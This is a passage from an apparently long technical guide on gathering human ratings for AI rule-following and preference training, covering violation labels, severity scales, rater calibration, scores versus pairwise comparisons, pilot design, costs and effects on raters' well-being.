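If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the label is "break" and 2.30 when it is "follow", so confident mistakes change the model most. The average loss over many similar cases is lowest when p equals the share labelled "break".

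The result is a probability of violation, not a measure of severity. It also leaves out some of the raters' doubt because it excludes "unsure" ratings. If ten people rate similar dialogues and four say "break", two say "follow" and four are unsure, the rule model learns a probability of 4 out of 6, or 67%, even though only 40% of the raters said "break".

A developer can keep more of this doubt by using fractions for y. If experts review a sample of "probably break" ratings and confirm 70% of them, the developer can set y to 0.7 for that step and use the same loss.

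The simplest way to train a model on severity scores is regression, where the model predicts a number and the loss is its squared difference from the rater's score. This treats the distance from "none" to "minor" as equal to the distance from "moderate" to "severe", which few people would accept. Averaging the raters' scores before training also hides disagreement, since two zeros and two fours have the same average as four twos.

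*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) avoids the second problem by having the model predict what share of raters will choose each score. If five people give scores of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the target is 20% at 0, 60% at 1 and 20% at 2. One possible loss is the earth mover's distance, which multiplies each share that has to move by the number of steps it moves, then adds the results. Predicting that everyone will choose 1 gives a loss of 0.4, and predicting that everyone will choose 4 gives a loss of 3. This loss still treats every step as the same size.

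Ordinal regression uses the order of the steps without assuming that they are evenly spaced. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses it to train reward models on graded feedback. The model gives a response a hidden score h and also learns a threshold t_k at the top of each level k except the highest:

P(level k or lower) = σ(t_k − h)

Suppose the threshold between "none" and "low" is 0, the threshold between "low" and "high" is 3, and a response has a score of 1:

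- P(none) = σ(0 − 1) = 0.27
- P(low) = σ(3 − 1) − σ(0 − 1) = 0.61
- P(high) = 1 − σ(3 − 1) = 0.12

The loss is the negative log probability of the level the rater chose. In this example, "low" covers three units of the hidden score, but another level could cover one unit or ten if that fit the ratings better.

### Choosing a cutoff

Reinforcement learning can use the rule model's predicted probability of a violation directly as part of the reward, but a filter that withholds responses needs a cutoff. If showing a violation is nine times as bad as withholding a harmless response, the filter should withhold any response whose probability of being a violation is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

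This works only if the probabilities are accurate for ordinary use, and probing makes them too high. Suppose the violation rate for the financial rule is 1% in ordinary conversations, compared with 16% in Sparrow's data. The odds of a violation are then 1 to 99 instead of 16 to 84, about 19 times lower. If the rule model assigns a response a 50% probability of breaking the rule, the corrected probability is about 5%, so the filter should let the response through. The correction assumes that violations in ordinary use look like those that probers provoke, which a developer should check on real conversations.

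Merging the steps of a scale into two categories can also make scores look more reliable than they are. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compares a language model's severity scores from 1 to 5 with people's scores, then counts scores of 3 and above as unsafe. Agreement was consistently higher after this change. But merging steps can never lower raw agreement, because scores that matched before still match. The result supports using the model to separate safe from unsafe, but not to judge severity.

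### What violation scores do well

Violation scores have a zero point, which pairwise comparisons lack. They can also be compared across prompts, because "definitely break" means the same for a question about index funds as for one about pensions.

The scores also show which rule a new version of the model breaks more often, whereas if it only loses more comparisons, the developer has to work out why. For example, if the violation rate for the financial rule rises from 5% to 12%, the developer can ask probers to concentrate on that rule.

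Developers should keep the original ratings even if they train on only two labels. They can later move the cutoff without paying for new ratings, for example by counting "unsure" as a violation before launching the model for bank customers.

### Strict raters, unused steps and uneven intervals

Two raters can see the same violation and still give it different scores. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) describes several habits that cause this. Some people use only the ends of a scale, while others give nearly everything the same few scores. Raters are drawn to the middle of a scale with an odd number of points, whereas an even number forces them to take a side.

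The first remedy is to show raters anchored examples, with one response for each step of the scale, so they have less need to guess what "moderate" means. The examples should come from the same domain as the responses being rated and include cases just on either side of each boundary between steps.

The developer can then check how each rater uses the scale. Mishra and colleagues compare a rater's scores with simple safe or unsafe verdicts from trained raters, or with the scores of other people in the crowd. Their method tests two things:

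- **Higher scores should mean more violations.** Suppose the trained raters find violations in 5% of the responses that someone scores 0, 30% of those scored 1, 28% of those scored 2 and 90% of those scored 3. That person's 1 and 2 carry the same information, and the developer can merge them.
- **Violations should score higher than harmless responses.** The measure is the chance that a random violation gets a higher score than a random harmless response, with ties counting as failures. Someone who gives every response a 2 gets zero.

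A rater who uses only the ends of the scale may still separate violations from harmless responses perfectly. These ratings are good enough for training on "break" and "follow" labels, but they provide little information about how severe a violation is.

Per-rater calibration can correct for differences in strictness. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to ratings of summaries. For violation scores against one rule, it becomes

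log (P(score c + 1) / P(score c)) = θ − ρ − τ_c

Here θ is the severity of the response, ρ is the rater's leniency, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving from step c to the next. If θ = 1 and τ_c = 0, a strict rater with ρ = −1 is about 7.4 times as likely to choose the higher step as the lower one, while a lenient rater with ρ = 1 is equally likely to choose either. Differences in leniency can therefore account for the raters' different scores, and the response still has a single severity.

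Because each step has its own τ_c, the model also allows uneven intervals. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the order of these values to check whether a scale is working. If moving from 1 to 2 is easier than moving from 0 to 1, then 1 is never the most likely score. The developer should redefine or remove that step.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that, with calibration, raters don't need to give the same answers as long as each is consistent. A reliably strict rater is more useful than one who is strict on some days and lenient on others. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the usual models assume this consistency, both across items and over the course of a rater's work. A rater may be strict about insults and lenient about financial advice, or grow more lenient after reading hundreds of dialogues.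 Estimating leniency separately for each rule accounts for differences between rules, and repeating a few responses at intervals reveals changes over time.

Raters also need to score some of the same responses. Otherwise, the model can't distinguish a lenient rater from one who happened to receive mild responses.

Even with plenty of overlap, calibration can leave the zero point undetermined. Adding 1 to the severity of every response and 1 to the leniency of every rater leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether the responses are mild or the raters are all lenient. The developer has to set the line by deciding the correct verdict on some responses in advance and having every rater score them. Response B is a good choice because it is close to the line, and the developer has already decided that hints count as advice.

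## How consistent raters are in each format

Calibration can correct for a rater who is consistently strict, but not for one who would score the same response differently on another day. Many researchers expect comparisons to be more consistent than scores. The evidence only partly supports this, and most of it comes from tasks unlike checking a response against a rule.

### Scoring and comparing the same things

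Shah and colleagues gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs. They recruited 100 people for each task and randomly assigned each person to score items one at a time or to compare them in pairs. In one task, people either estimated how much of its box each circle filled or chose the bigger of two circles.

The researchers turned the scores into comparisons so they could measure both groups in the same way. If someone gave one circle 30% and the next 25%, that counted as calling the first one bigger. Five tasks had right answers, so their error was the share of comparisons that were wrong, with a tied score counting as half an error. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so their error was how often people disagreed with each other.

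The researchers later revised several of the figures for the journal version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published in 2016:

| Task | Comparing, 2014 | Scoring, 2014 | Comparing, 2016 | Scoring, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
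| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

The 2014 figures strongly favor comparing, especially for city distances, where people who gave scores did little better than guessing. In the revised figures, the gap between the two methods for city distances shrinks from 29 percentage points to 3. Comparing still has the lower error in six of the seven tasks, with scoring slightly better for taglines, and comparing was faster in all seven. But its error is lower by more than four points only for circles and piano notes, which people judge by eye and ear. Deciding whether a response gives financial advice is probably more like rating a tagline than judging a circle or a note.

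### Why converted scores stay noisier

Shah and colleagues conclude from their results that people don't compare two things by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting. If people did, a score would contain everything that a comparison does and more, and a developer should always collect scores and convert them to comparisons when necessary by checking which is higher.

When a developer subtracts one score from another, the result contains the errors of both. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ_c, the difference has an error with standard deviation √2 × σ_c. Suppose two circles fill 30% and 34% of their boxes, and a person's estimates are typically off by 10 points. The difference is then typically off by about 14 points, and the person puts the circles in the wrong order 39% of the time. If the same person can judge the difference directly with an error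 of 3 points, they get the order wrong 9% of the time. Converting the scores can't recover that accuracy, because the person never made the direct comparison.

The experiment's design also favored scoring somewhat, because the researchers compared scores from the same person. Someone who overestimated every circle by 10 points still got the order right. A developer who has different raters score the two responses would lose that advantage unless they calibrate the scores first.

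Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested whether the two formats produce different answers. They used 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted from scores, taken from six of the seven tasks. They measured the gap between the two sets, then pooled the answers, repeatedly split them at random into sets of the original sizes, and checked how often a random split produced a gap as large. The p-value was 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But extra noise in one format would be enough to produce this result, so it doesn't show that people care about different things when they score and when they compare.

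### When comparing gives better estimates

A single comparison contains less information than a score, even if it is more accurate. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives better estimates of quality once a developer has combined many judgements. Take d items and n judgements. If the developer spreads n scores evenly over the items, the expected squared error for each item is

d × σ_c² / n

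For comparisons spread evenly over all the pairs, with noise σ_o, the researchers proved that the best achievable worst-case error lies between

0.0008 × κ × d × σ_o² / n and (5 / κ²) × d × σ_o² / n

Here κ depends on how widely the items can differ in quality relative to the noise, and is at most 1/4. The proof assumes normally distributed errors and a large enough n.

All three expressions contain d / n, so which format is better depends on the noise, not on the number of items or judgements. Pairwise comparison is better only if its noise is low enough.

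The theorem leaves many cases unsettled. Even when κ is 1/4, it guarantees that comparing is better only if scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons, and that scoring is better only if scores have less than about a seventieth of the noise of comparisons. Most real tasks will fall between these two thresholds. Shah and colleagues draw more useful practical advice from the theorem, which is to collect a few judgements in each format on items with known answers and measure the noise.

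They also tested the combined estimates directly. They repeatedly drew five people at random from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that an estimate puts in the right order, minus the share it puts in the wrong order:

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
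| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks. Scores gave slightly better values for spelling mistakes, where the noise in the two formats was most similar in the original figures. The city-distance results deserve less weight because the journal version repeats them unchanged, even though it cuts the error of individual scores from 46% to 20%. A tau of 0.085 means that about 54% of pairs were in the right order, which is hard to reconcile with individuals getting 80% right.

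The accuracy of the estimates also depends on which pairs are compared. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, estimates were much worse when each item was compared only with its neighbours in a chain than when every item was compared with the same central item, because errors build up along a chain. A developer who wants to place ten responses on one scale can avoid this by including one common response in every comparison.

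Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, defend scores against a different objection, the common belief that only the order of each rater's scores is worth keeping when raters use a scale in different and unknown ways. They consider two raters who each see one of two items, assigned at random. With only one score per rater, there is no order to use, so anyone relying on order alone can only guess.

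Wang and Shah trust a large gap between scores more than a small one. In their example, the first rater would give the weaker item 1 and the better item 5, while the second would give them 6 and 8. Each rater scores only one item, so the scores are either 1 for the weaker and 8 for the better, or 6 for the weaker and 5 for the better. Always picking the item with the higher score is right half the time. They instead pick it with a probability that rises with the gap x. One formula they suggest, (1 + x / (1 + x)) / 2, picks the better item 94% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second, or 59% on average. They prove that the method always beats guessing, however the raters use the scale, as long as each gives better items higher scores.

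Raters' scores are most likely to match their own rankings when they take their time, as in peer review. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowd work, where the two may not match. A rater who reads a whole dialogue and checks it against a rule probably falls between these two cases.

### Scores and preferences for the same responses

Bansal and colleagues tested the two formats on text from a language model. They took 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen people scored the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each item in each format, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. This table shows the share of pairs with each combination of results:

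| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first is better | Comparison: second is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Scores: first is better** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Scores: second is better** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs and different results for 59.4%. (The paper's introduction says people's results differed for 58% of pairs, but that figure is for GPT-3.5, which did the same tasks.) Given how often each answer occurred, 33% of pairs would match by chance, so kappa is only 0.11.

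Most of the inconsistency between the two formats involves ties. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Both formats gave a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winner was the same in about 66% of those (kappa = 0.32). The two formats gave opposite winners in about 14% of all pairs.

Different people used each format, so some of these differences would have appeared even if everyone had used the same one. Bansal and colleagues measured how much raters agreed when they all made comparisons. They checked one rater's choice against the combined choice of three others, gave half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Giving the same half credit in the table above yields 40.6% plus half of 45%, or 63.1%. Changing the format as well as the rater therefore reduced agreement very little, if at all. The comparison isn't exact, because the combined answers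 of three people are steadier than one person's answer, which could hide a real effect of the format. Still, the 59.4% disagreement rate on its own is weak evidence that the format changes people's judgement.

Other results also suggest that many of the inconsistencies came from close calls. The two responses' scores differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats produced the same winner, and by 1.28 when they produced opposite winners. The people comparing the pairs also disagreed with each other more on the inconsistent ones.

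Some raters seemed to look for different things. In one example, the model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither response contained a blank. People who scored the responses individually gave the first 4 or 5 out of 7 and the second 1 or 2, listing the instructions the second had broken, including the word limit. Yet two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Scoring a single response may encourage people to check it against the instructions, which would make it a good format for rules. But the researchers collected explanations for only 50 pairs, and their abstract mentions a case that seems to show the opposite.

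Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for two responses shown together. On 58% of 500 pairs, the order of these scores conflicted with the order of the scores given to each response separately. Raters gave scores in both cases, so unless the conflict is mostly noise, seeing a second response is enough to change the score of the first.

### Each evaluation favoured its own format

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, this time using judgements from GPT-3.5. For 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked the best. People judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, again by scoring or by comparing. A randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

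| How people judged the result | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Scoring | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each way of judging favoured the reward model trained on the same format. The model trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared, but the model trained on scores led by only 0.7 points when people scored, which is well within the margin of error for 553 instructions.

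The reversal was clearer with a different reward model, RoBERTa-Large, and GPT-3.5 as the judge. When GPT-3.5 scored the responses, training on scores won by 47.7% to 42.0%. When it compared them, training on comparisons won by 47.3% to 43.9%. The reversal remained when Bansal and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons before training, so that both reward models learned in the same way. It therefore came from the judgements themselves, not the training method. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training judgements, and the reward models may have learned patterns specific to its judgements in each format.

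A developer who trains on preferences and then reports only how often people prefer the new model may therefore overstate the improvement. Scoring a sample of the responses as well would help show whether the gain depends on the format.

### Published agreement figures

Several projects have published figures for how often judgements of the same pair match:

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
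| WebGPT: which answer is more useful overall | 73% | – |
| Sparrow: which response is best | 67% | 0.44 |
| RMB, a benchmark for reward models: which response is more helpful | 70% | – |
| RMB: which response is less harmful | 86% | – |

WebGPT's and Sparrow's raters may have been about equally consistent, even though WebGPT's agreed more often. Two people guessing between two options match half the time, but with four options, which many of Sparrow's choices had, they match only a quarter of the time. If Sparrow's agreement rate and its alpha of 0.44 cover the same judgements, they imply that chance agreement was about 41%. If WebGPT's chance agreement was 50%, its 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, almost the same as Sparrow's alpha. Agreement rates also depend on whether a project leaves ties out, counts them as a separate answer or gives them half credit.

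The items raters judge also differ, and this can affect consistency a great deal even when the format stays the same. RMB's two figures both come from pairwise judgements but are 16 points apart. Raters can easily judge which response is more harmful when one explains how to make a weapon and the other refuses, but two decent explanations of index funds are hard to rank for helpfulness.

Comparing preferences with violation scores is harder still. Sparrow's alpha was 0.53 for whether a dialogue broke any specific rule, compared with 0.44 for preferences. But people had deliberately provoked violations in those dialogues, and alpha tends to be higher when violations are more common. A fair comparison requires raters to judge the same responses in both formats.

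### Tests on errors and severity

Machine translation offers a closer parallel to violation scores. In a method called MQM, people mark each error in a translation and say how severe it is, and the errors add up to a weighted score. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compares three ways of judging:

- **MQM:** mark the errors in one translation.
- **Side-by-side MQM:** mark the errors in two translations of the same text, shown together.
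- **Side-by-side ranking:** say which of two translations is better, without marking errors.

Raters agreed more in both side-by-side formats than in ordinary MQM. Side-by-side MQM also made raters mark errors more consistently. This suggests that much of the benefit of comparison comes from seeing two texts together, even when raters don't choose between them. A developer could therefore show two responses side by side and ask for a separate violation score for each.

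Higher agreement would not prove that those scores are more accurate. Suppose response B, which says that most people in this position buy an index fund, is shown beside a response that recommends borrowing to buy a single company's shares. Several raters might all judge that B follows the rule because it looks mild by contrast. A developer can test for this by showing B beside other responses and checking whether its score changes.

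Side-by-side ranking reliably identified the better translation systems, but it produced more ties and so missed some subtle differences. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite, with ties on 40.8% of pairs for scores and 30.9% for comparisons. This is probably because the scoring scales differ in fineness. A total of weighted errors can take many values, so two translations seldom get the same total, whereas a seven-point scale gives many different responses the same score. Sparrow's five-step scale would probably produce even more ties.

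Mishra and colleagues studied whether groups of safety raters respond differently to severity. They distinguish how severe a violation seems to a rater from the score the rater gives it. One rater may give a response a 2 and another a 4 because the second finds it more harmful, or because both find it equally harmful but the first avoids high scores. The researchers applied their method to two public datasets of safety ratings from different demographic groups.

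The method gives each rater or group two marks. The first measures whether higher scores go with more violations, and the second measures whether violations score higher than harmless responses. The researchers combine the marks with a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high, so marks of 0.3 and 0.9 give 0.45. The separate marks are often more informative, since a rater with a low first mark and a high second one can tell violations from harmless responses but not minor violations from severe ones.

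Both marks depend on who decides what counts as a violation, trained raters or the rest of the crowd. A low mark means only that a rater's judgments of harm differ from theirs. The rater may be clicking at random, or may come from a community that recognizes insults the guidelines overlook.

### Noise and differences in values

Collecting more ratings per response helps when raters disagree because they are tired or hurried, since the average will move closer to what they would say with more care. When they disagree because they hold different values, more ratings will only measure the split more precisely, and the developer has to decide whose judgement should count or keep the groups' ratings separate.

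Rastogi and colleagues found that preferences in 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi differed significantly by age, gender and region. These are differences in taste rather than mistakes. The method was the same as in their test of scores and comparisons, except that they shuffled people between groups. A developer can also use it to test whether groups' preferences about model responses differ by more than chance, but still has to find out why.

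Asking people to judge the same items twice helps to separate noise from values. Say that raters choose between two responses and give the same answer the second time in 82% of cases. If everyone makes random mistakes at the same rate, that rate is 10%, because two answers match when both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are mistaken (0.1 × 0.1). Two raters with identical views would then also match 82% of the time. If they match only 66% of the time, their views must differ on some share v of the pairs:

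0.82 × (1 − v) + 0.18 × v = 0.66

This gives v = 0.25, so the raters hold different views on about a quarter of the pairs. The calculation is rough because some pairs are harder than others, and people who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. A developer needs repeated judgements to make even this rough estimate.

A third possibility with a written rule is that raters who hold the same values read its wording differently, as with response B. The developer can settle that by rewriting the rule. For a rule on insults or stereotypes, it is worth checking first whether raters disagree along group lines, because a tidier definition could impose one group's view on the others.

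### A pilot of both formats

None of these studies can tell a developer which format will work better for a particular rule. Shah and colleagues used mostly simple tasks, while Bansal and colleagues used different people for each format and asked about general quality. A small pilot can avoid both problems by having the same raters judge the same responses in both formats:

1. Collect 200 pairs of responses to prompts like those the model will meet, with plenty of cases near the line. For about 50 pairs, decide in advance whether each response breaks the rule and which one keeps closer to it.
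2. Recruit 12 raters and give each of them 50 pairs, so that three people judge every pair.
3. Ask about the same rule in both formats: "Does this response break the rule?" and "Which response keeps closer to the rule?" Allow ties in the comparisons, since scores can tie too.
4. Have half the raters score first and the other half compare first. Leave at least a week between the formats, and shuffle the order of the responses.
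5. After another week, have each rater repeat 20 pairs in both formats.
6. Convert the scores into comparisons, and count a tie on one side only as half a match.

The developer can then calculate how often raters agree with themselves, how often they agree with each other, and how often a rater's scores and comparisons favor the same response. Random mistakes lower the last figure even if the format has no effect on judgment. If raters repeat 85% of their comparisons and 80% of their converted scores, random mistakes alone would reduce agreement between the formats to about 82%. A result of 80% would be no cause for concern, but 60% would suggest that the format is changing what people judge.

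| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters often contradict themselves in both formats | The rule is unclear, or the task is too hard or too rushed | Fix the rule or the task before choosing a format |
| Raters contradict themselves much more in one format | That format is noisier for this rule | Use the other, or collect more ratings per response |
| Raters are consistent with themselves but not with each other | They read the rule differently or hold different values | Ask for reasons, and compare groups of raters |
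| Raters are consistent within each format but not between them | The formats draw attention to different things | Read the conflicting cases and decide which judgement the model should learn |

With 200 pairs, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about six points, so the pilot will detect a gap as large as the one for circles but not as small as the one for spelling mistakes. A small gap is a reason to choose the format on other grounds.

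The developer can use the 50 settled pairs to catch raters who are consistently wrong. It can check whether raters order these responses correctly in each format, and whether the original scores also place each response on the correct side of the violation threshold.

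## What each format costs

If a pilot finds little difference in consistency between the formats, the developer may choose based on cost. Cost depends on the price of each judgement, how many judgements the design needs, whether experts must make them, and how much work has to be repeated when a rule changes. The developer also has to consider how reading harmful text affects raters.

### Time per judgement

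In crowdwork experiments by Shah and colleagues, workers took a median of 84 seconds to compare distances between cities and 305 seconds to estimate them. For taglines, the medians were 251 seconds to compare and 342 seconds to score.

These are times for a whole task, and the comparing version probably asked for fewer answers, with one choice per pair instead of one number per item. Someone estimating distances had to enter sixteen numbers, while someone comparing them may have made only eight choices. The last column of this table assumes that each item appeared in just one pair, which gives the longest possible time per choice. It covers the six tasks with an even number of items:

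| Task | Items | Whole task, comparing | Whole task, scoring | Per score | Per choice, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 144 s | 525 s | 65.6 s | 36.0 s |
| City distances | 16 | 84 s | 305 s | 19.1 s | 10.5 s |
| Ages | 10 | 31 s | 70 s | 7.0 s | 6.2 s |
| Piano notes | 10 | 66 s | 134 s | 13.4 s | 13.2 s |
| Search results | 20 | 105 s | 185 s | 9.3 s | 10.5 s |
| Taglines | 10 | 251 s | 342 s | 34.2 s | 50.2 s |

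On this assumption, choosing is much faster than scoring only for spelling mistakes and distances, where scoring means counting errors or estimating miles. Choosing between two taglines could even take longer than scoring one, because the rater has to read both.

Participants received 20 cents per task in either format. At the median times, that is about $8.60 an hour for comparing distances and $2.40 for estimating them. When a developer pays a flat rate per task, a slower format lowers the raters' hourly pay without raising the developer's cost.

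More recent studies also suggest that comparing saves time on deciding but not on reading. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage for comparing captions. Rating a caption took only about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading.

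The gap is larger when scoring means working through a list. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents written by a language model. They took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one document against a rubric and 1.92 minutes to compare two. The researchers had told the model to write at three levels of quality, and comparisons favoured the document meant to be higher quality more often than rubric scores did (66.9% against 54.2%). But those documents were usually longer, and a follow-up test linked about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance to length. Yang and colleagues note that the lawyers may have saved some of the time by taking shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document.

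The amount of checking can affect rater time more than the format does. WebGPT's comparisons took about ten minutes each because raters had to read two answers and check references. At that rate, the 21,548 comparisons that Nakano and colleagues collected would have taken about 3,600 hours. To measure agreement, they also had every rater do the same 100 or so comparisons, which would take one person about 17 hours.

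When reading takes most of the time, asking raters for extra detail can add little to the total. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds, or 9% more, when they also highlighted passages and ticked reasons. By contrast, raters for *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) made a judgement in under a minute, then spent about five minutes explaining it aloud. A developer who wants reasons for every judgement should offer boxes to tick and keep spoken explanations for a small sample.

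### Number of judgements

Five responses to a prompt need five scores but form ten pairs. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses, so comparing every pair can take longer overall even when each comparison is quicker than scoring a response. At the lawyers' median times, comparing every pair of five documents takes 19 minutes, while scoring each document takes 24 minutes in total. The two methods take about the same time for six documents, and scoring is faster for more than six.

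The developer doesn't have to compare every pair. Shah and colleagues show that a well-chosen subset is enough if it links all the responses. Linking five responses takes at least four comparisons, but with so few, a single mistaken choice can put a response in the wrong place in the ranking.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, and combines the two. Once comparisons link a group of responses, rating one also changes the estimates for the others. For example, if raters found A slightly better than B, a high rating for B is also evidence that A is good.

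Each added rule requires another score for every response. Scoring five responses on all 23 of Sparrow's rules takes 115 scores, and comparing every pair of responses on every rule would take 230 comparisons.

### A budget for 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and pays raters $20 an hour. Reading a response takes one minute. After that, choosing between two responses takes 30 seconds, and checking one rule takes 15. The developer considers three designs, each with one rater per judgement:

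- **Overall preference:** one rater reads all five responses to a prompt and compares all ten pairs.
- **Every rule:** raters score each response against all 23 rules. Each rater checks at most five rules, as Sparrow's raters did, so five people have to read every response.
- **One targeted rule:** a rater scores each response against the rule it seems most likely to break.

| Design | Judgements | Hours | Cost | Cost if reading takes 5 minutes |
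|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 10,000 | 167 | $3,300 | $10,000 |
| Every rule | 115,000 | 896 | $17,900 | $51,300 |
| One targeted rule | 5,000 | 104 | $2,100 | $8,800 |

The last column is closer to WebGPT's task, where a rater spent ten minutes on two answers. Slower reading roughly triples the cost of the overall preferences and quadruples the cost of the targeted scores, which brings the two closer in price.

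Targeting has the lowest total cost but provides only about 217 scores per rule, compared with 5,000 when raters check every rule. Each score costs 42 cents instead of 16, because the rater reads a whole response to check one rule. Targeting therefore finds violations more cheaply only if the chosen rule is broken at least 2.7 times as often as a rule picked at random. This threshold should be easy to meet when probers were trying to break that rule, but harder with ordinary conversations, where the developer has to guess which rule is at risk.

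The number of judgements also affects the cost when a language model makes them. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues spent $150 on 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 on 46,500 comparisons. The comparisons cost four times as much because there were nearly twice as many and the researchers asked for each one in both orders, which doubled the number of queries. Each query cost about 0.6 cents in either format, though prices have changed since then.

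### Paying for expertise

The budget's $20 an hour is a rate for raters without specialist skills. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from large law firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125. These are estimates of what the time was worth, since many of the lawyers volunteered. At the median times, a rubric score would cost about $79 at the higher rate and $10 at the lower, while a comparison would cost about $32 or $4.

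Prices for medical judgements vary even more. Doctors with at least five years' practice received $4 per item judged for *ProMedical* (2026). In *TN-Eval* (2025), a licensed therapist's evaluation of one therapy note cost $190. The amount of work per item probably explains much of the difference, so a developer comparing prices also needs to know how long each judgement takes.

Writing the criteria can cost as much as applying them. For *ProfBench* (2025), professionals wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of them. The professionals then judged three responses on every criterion, giving a yes or no and a short justification each time, or 45 to 180 answers per task. Their hourly pay was often higher than in a full-time job in their field. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical test for language models, paid doctors about 11,000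 yen per case, which covered half an hour to prepare the case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers.

The developer can spread the cost of writing criteria over many uses. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for notes produced by an AI system. They report 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. The clinicians produced 3,108 accepted rubrics but the study used only 1,646, so each rubric used cost about $56. A language model applied each case's two rubrics to ten notes from each of seven versions of the system, which brings the clinicians' share of the cost down to about $1.60 per note.

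Those rubrics became less useful as the system improved. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and at least a quarter of the notes from the last three versions got full marks. A rubric can't show which of two notes is better if both have full marks, so the developer will eventually have to pay experts for harder criteria.

Rules can also reduce the expert time a project needs. Choosing the better of two answers about a drug may require a doctor, because one answer could be better written but wrong about the dose. Most people can tell whether an answer recommends a dose. A developer who scores rules separately can give that question to ordinary raters and ask doctors only whether the dose is safe.

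### Harm to raters

Collecting violation scores exposes people to text that breaks the rules. In an earlier study cited by Glaese and colleagues, 62.3% of raters said labelling toxic language affected their well-being more than labelling other text did. The Sparrow team therefore began with two pilots, of 20 and 100 raters. Nobody in either pilot reported a worse effect than from similar tasks without harmful language.

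The team kept asking the same question once the main work began. Probers reported a worse effect in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%). Among the people who rated finished dialogues, 13 of 209 did (6.2%). The second figure may be higher because these raters had to read a dialogue before they could decide to skip it. A short description of the topic beforehand would let them skip it without reading it, although one rater said even being asked to consider a task could be upsetting.

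Probers have more control over what they see, but they have to write the provocations themselves. One prober felt bad about things they had typed and wanted the researchers to know that they didn't believe what they had written. The researchers then added a note to the instructions saying they understood that conversations might not reflect a person's beliefs.

These percentages may be too low. People who find the work upsetting may quit before answering many surveys, and answers given right after a task won't show effects that build up over months.

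Glaese and colleagues set strict limits on how many examples of each harm they collected and how often one person could see certain harms. They raised a limit only if raters reported no effect on their well-being. They suspect that letting raters skip tasks without penalty and mixing harmful and harmless rules both helped, but they tested neither. Skipping may also distort the data. If the people most hurt by a stereotype skip tasks about it, the remaining scores will come from people who mind it less.

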